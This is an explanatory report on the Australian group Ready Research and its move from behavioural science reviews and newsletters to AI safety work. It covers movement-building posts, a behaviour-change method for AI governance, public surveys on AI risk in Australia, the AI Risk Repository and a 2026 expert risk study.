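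The response to the database was modest. The director of one effective charity would not have used it personally but might have passed it to a researcher. A board member of The Life You Can Save found the social media posts very helpful. By the end of the series, Slattery had signed up 25 decision makers for a single newsletter the following year, and he was considering merging the work with similar projects.

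Slattery's EA Behavioral Science Newsletter was broader in scope. One 2023 issue listed 20 publications, 9 preprints and articles, and 7 forum posts, along with events, jobs and a researcher profile. In it, the editors announced that the newsletter was joining Habit Weekly, a much larger behavioural science newsletter, as a sister publication, and advertised for a volunteer to manage the EA newsletter. They did not give a subscriber count. The EA Forum lists the newsletter as related to Ready Research, so it may never have formally belonged to the group.

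The most popular piece by any of the four was Noetel's "We all teach: here's how to do it better", from September 2022, which has 180 points on the EA Forum, where readers vote posts up or down. The summaries of the giving and diet reviews have 67 and 45 points, and received one comment in total. In December 2022 Noetel posted a draft plan for a free online course on "doing good better", which has 41 points. In November 2023 Grundy posted a summary of her talk on the role of behavioural science in effective altruism (44 points) and a beginner's guide to surveys that measure a project's impact (60 points). She posted a guide to setting priorities a month later (19 points). Votes show that people liked a post and perhaps that they read it, but it is unknown whether anyone taught better or ran a better survey afterwards.

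The group planned to work on institutional decision-making next. READI announced this plan in 2021, and Ready Research repeated it in June 2022. The group's forum posts include no review on the subject, and by November 2022 Slattery was writing about AI safety.

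## How did the group turn to AI risk?

The earliest public sign of the turn is a talk Saeri gave at an effective altruism conference in Australia in July 2022. He argued that behaviour science could improve AI governance, meaning how people make decisions about developing and using AI, and the institutions that help them decide well. He published a written version on 1 December. By then Slattery had begun a series on the AI safety community, the people trying to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. The EA Forum lists seven posts about AI under the group's name between 25 November 2022 and 28 March 2023. Slattery and Saeri each wrote three, and Grundy wrote one. Noetel gave feedback on at least four.

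Saeri explained his interest most fully. On an undated poster for an AI event at Monash, he wrote that a superintelligent AI would change society more than steam power or electricity had. He thought governments struggle to manage such changes because they happen fast and involve many people with different incentives. In his newsletter profile that December, he said he was learning about AI governance outside his Monash job.

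Slattery explained why he wrote his series, but not why he chose AI. In *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building*, he said he had asked many people in the AI safety community how to build it. Their vocabulary, opinions and priorities varied so much that he decided to write down his own understanding before taking a role.

Slattery also had a grant from the FTX Regranting Program to explore this kind of work. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded many effective altruist projects, filed for bankruptcy two weeks before the first post in the series. He wrote that he didn't know whether he would use the grant, and he asked supporters to promise to reimburse him if he had to pay it back.

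### Slattery's plan for the AI safety community

Slattery's *Part 1* (2022) divides the AI safety community into four overlapping groups. Strategy researchers work out broad plans, governance researchers try to influence particular decisions by governments and companies, and technical researchers study AI systems and try to make them safer. Movement builders recruit, train and connect people for all three kinds of work. One reader saw no reason to separate strategy from governance, since governance researchers already thought about overall strategy. Slattery replied that he was describing the community as it was, and that some strategy work, such as forecasting AI progress, had little to do with governance.

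In the second post, he proposed three measures of success for movement builders: the number and quality of contributors, the value of what they contribute, and how well they coordinate. Slattery made the main claim of the series in the third post, arguing that nobody agreed on what movement building was or which projects were good, and that this uncertainty discouraged people from doing it. As a result, in his view, too few people were helping researchers to find staff, share results or avoid repeating each other's work.

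His main remedy was "fractional movement building", in which most people working on AI safety spend part of their time on the community. He suggested that technical experts might give 10 per cent of their time to conferences, mentoring and teaching, and that people with one or two years' experience of machine learning might give 25 to 75 per cent. One reader liked the idea and said that about half the movement builders they knew already worked this way. They also thought that if everyone agreed on which projects mattered most, it would more likely be groupthink than wisdom.

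Slattery described himself as a non-expert and offered $20 for the most useful comments. The case for fractional movement building depends on whether an hour of mentoring does more for AI safety than an hour of research, but he had no data on this, and his percentages were only illustrations. He also took seriously the worry that rapid recruitment could do harm, and said he did not necessarily want to speed it up.

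### Why people hesitate to join

On 24 January 2023, Grundy published a post about why people want to work on AI safety but don't. She based it mainly on her own experience and a couple of conversations with other learners, and did not run a survey. She believed that AI safety was important and urgent but did not want to work on it, though she wished she did. An introductory course helped her work out why.

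She described three barriers. A world with advanced AI was hard to picture because most introductions explained what AI might do and how it worked, but not what living with it would be like. Newcomers also couldn't tell how much programming they needed to know. And the field used a lot of jargon, often without explaining it well.

Grundy recommended that anyone who says your doctor could one day be an AI also describe the steps towards it, starting with a program that suggests diagnoses to a human doctor. She also asked for plain-language summaries and a list of careers sorted by the technical skill they require. One reader doubted that anyone could write such a list yet, because the field had few established careers outside technical research and engineering. Another said the main obstacles had been impostor syndrome and a poor fit with open-ended research, neither of which is among Grundy's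 three barriers. Her account is useful as a set of ideas to test, but it can't show how common each barrier is.

### Who needs to do what differently?

Saeri made the group's clearest case for bringing behaviour science to AI in a post of 1 December 2022. His premise was that a policy has no effect until somebody acts on it. A law requiring safety checks works only if companies carry them out, and an AI policy fellowship works only if suitable people apply and later take policy jobs. He concluded that anyone who wants better AI governance should ask "who needs to do what differently" and find out what would lead those people to do it.

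In his work with governments and large organisations, Saeri had found that most skip this second step. They educate, pay or punish people because that is what they usually do, without checking what influences the behaviour. After a failure, some told him the reason had been obvious. Others were sure they knew why people weren't joining a programme, but research showed they were wrong. This is also a reason to be cautious about Grundy's post, since she was generalising from herself.

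Saeri illustrated the method with audit trails, which are records of how a company built an AI system, kept so that an outside auditor can check it. An audit trail might include where the training data came from, who gave permission to use it, and who could be harmed by the product. He took the idea from a 2021 paper in *Science* by Shahar Avin and colleagues, who recommended audit trails so that developers could show that they deserve trust.

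In the example, a respected non-profit with limited resources wants AI companies to be more open. It first chooses a behaviour and an audience, using published research, interviews and a formal comparison of the options. Saeri skipped the details of this step and assumed the non-profit had chosen to get machine learning teams in mid-size companies to document their development work.

Next it diagnoses what helps or prevents the behaviour, through interviews, surveys or observation. Saeri sorted the possible influences into three kinds:

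- **Awareness and ability.** The teams knew about audit trails in other industries but had never used them in machine learning.
- **Social and physical context.** Most teams used customers' data, so detailed records might break privacy rules. They also released new versions so quickly that even internal paperwork fell behind.
- **Motivation.** Some teams liked the idea because a reputation for responsibility would help them to hire and keep staff. Others felt that small companies already faced too much regulation.

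The non-profit chooses an intervention only after this. Saeri listed nine kinds, including training, persuasion, rewards, penalties and giving teams more time. The non-profit has no power to fine anyone, so it can rule out penalties. It could help to develop documentation software, but this might achieve little if companies don't already have good documentation habits for it to support. A prize for the best audit trail would be cheap to expand, though it might not affect companies with no chance of winning. The non-profit would test its choice in a small trial to see whether it was practical, changed behaviour and could grow. If the trial worked, a regulator might later make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

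Saeri made clear that he had invented all of the user research in this example, including the teams' views, to illustrate the steps. The example is therefore not evidence of what AI companies think or which intervention would work. He also pointed to a real study of the same kind, a 2022 pilot of a documentation system at an organisation that monitors the safety of medicines.

The example also assumes that more documentation makes AI safer, though Saeri conceded that the non-profit might not know which kinds of record reduce risk. He recommended behaviour as a measure of progress because anyone can count it, but a company could produce more documents every year without making its systems any safer.

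Saeri's choice of mid-size companies is also a difficulty. He chose them because there are at least dozens of them, and behaviour science works best with large numbers. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, which are behind most worries about catastrophe. He acknowledged that a small number of organisations may call for different methods. At the leading developers, what influences a typical team may matter less than what a few executives decide and what their competitors are doing.

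The post received no comments, so none of these objections came from its readers. Saeri's basic argument still holds despite them. His method includes laws and penalties as well as persuasion, and even a strict law depends on whether companies comply. He also argued that asking about specific actions could help engineers, regulators and social scientists work together, and that officials who find talk of human extinction strange already accept behaviour science as a normal part of policy.

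### Language models as research tools

Saeri's other two posts were about using AI. In January 2023 he described transcribing interviews with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program. A 25-minute interview took about seven and a half minutes to transcribe and cost 23 US cents, roughly a seventieth of the price of a human service. He then had GPT-3, an early language model, summarise the transcript and pick out its themes. He judged the results useful for quick work, but he presented only one interview and did not compare the themes with a human researcher's.

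The interviews were with people from Australia and New Zealand who had taken an AI safety course in late 2022. Saeri was already well involved in the subject by then, having designed new governance material for the course and led a discussion group.

In March Saeri wrote a story comparing a language model to a vast unmapped country, with the user's question as a compass. He wrote it after meeting an expert who had asked ChatGPT for references and received false ones. The expert had assumed that ChatGPT looked up stored records, as a search engine does. He used the story to explain why a model that has learned patterns from millions of references can produce a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

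### Asking Australians about AI

The group's first large study of AI risk was the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which Ready Research and the University of Queensland designed and ran. They surveyed 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to strengthen the effective altruism movement, funded the work. A team member estimated that the project took three people about two weeks of full-time work each.

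The team filled quotas for age, gender and state, much as SCRUB had, but also corrected for education. It used a statistical model to estimate how people of each sex, age, state and level of education would answer, then weighted the estimates by the number of such people in the 2021 census. This improved on SCRUB's quotas, but it can't correct for other differences, such as a greater interest in technology among people who join online survey panels.

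About four in ten Australians supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it. Of 14 possible harms, respondents worried most about AI acting in unsafe ways that conflict with human values, and least about surveillance and biased decisions. When asked to choose the government's top three priorities for AI, they most often picked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Nine in ten wanted a national regulator for AI. About a third thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

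Several readers were surprised that people put remote disasters ahead of present harms. One worried that the survey had led people to overstate their concern, because their answers were so close to the views of specialists in existential risk. A team member replied that members of the public had also given a high estimate for extinction from AI, about 5 per cent, in an earlier forecasting tournament. The team member added that most people are poor at judging probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent, and that the answers might have differed if the questions had made the costs of regulation clearer.

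This reply answers only part of the worry, since both surveys could have overstated people's concern in the same way. A text-message poll by Roy Morgan (2025), an unconnected Australian polling firm, is a better check. It found that one in four respondents believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the result suggests that a substantial minority of Australians worry about extinction, even if SARA's figure of a third is somewhat high. It is less clear how much they worry day to day, or what they would give up to reduce the risk.

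### The AI Risk Repository

In August 2024 the four researchers listed Ready Research as an affiliation on a much larger project, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). It collected 777 descriptions of risks from 43 published classifications in a free database. Slattery, Saeri and Grundy also listed MIT FutureTech, and Noetel also listed the University of Queensland. Six other researchers from universities and AI safety organisations contributed.

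Slattery and colleagues called the project a meta-review, like the group's earlier work on giving and diet. This time they were combining lists of risks, so they had no effects to average. They started with existing classifications and changed the categories until every risk in the database fit.

They also used machine learning to rank the search results, so they could stop reading once relevant papers ran out. A software fault made the first model miss one of four papers they already knew were important. They switched to a second model, which placed the missing paper among the first two records each screener saw.

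The team classified each risk by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the AI is released. They also sorted the risks into seven subject areas, such as privacy, misinformation and misuse, divided into 23 narrower types. An AI was the cause of 51 per cent of the risks and a human was the cause of 34 per cent. The average document covered only 7 of the 23 types and none covered more than 16, which supports the team's claim that existing lists were incomplete.

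The total of 777 needs careful reading, as do the study counts in the giving review. The team recorded each risk as each document described it, so the same risk can appear many times. The percentages show how often people write about a risk, which may have little to do with how serious it is. For example, less than 1 per cent of the entries concerned the welfare of AI systems, and only 1 per cent concerned competition between developers.

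### Where the researchers were by 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) next asked experts which of these risks mattered most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 types of risk from the Repository over three rounds in late 2025, seeing each other's reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, though a financial loss of more than US$100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. They rated competition between developers, which is rare in the Repository, among the five most severe risks.

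The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert study. The bank reviewed the design, but Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the data or the conclusions. The members' AI work had begun with grants from within effective altruism, so a large bank was a new kind of funder for it.

The team had meanwhile repeated SARA with 933 Australians. Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The team also asked about trade-offs, which had not been prominent in the first survey, and 80 per cent said they would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

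UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) places Saeri and Noetel at the University of Queensland (UQ) and Slattery at MIT FutureTech. A University of the Sunshine Coast record of the study by Saeri and colleagues lists all three under MIT. This probably reflects MIT's role in the project, since Noetel is an associate professor of psychology at UQ and gave a UQ address in the paper. Saeri seems to work with both universities. *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls him a UQ researcher and director of the MIT AI Risk Index. Grundy did not co-write the expert study, and neither university account gives her current job.

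Neither Noetel's article on the second SARA survey nor the UQ News report on the expert study mentions Ready Research. Both are university publicity, and Monash's later accounts of SCRUB also left out READI, so the omission doesn't show that the group had no part in the work. But the August 2024 Repository is the most recent of these projects that clearly has the group's name on it.
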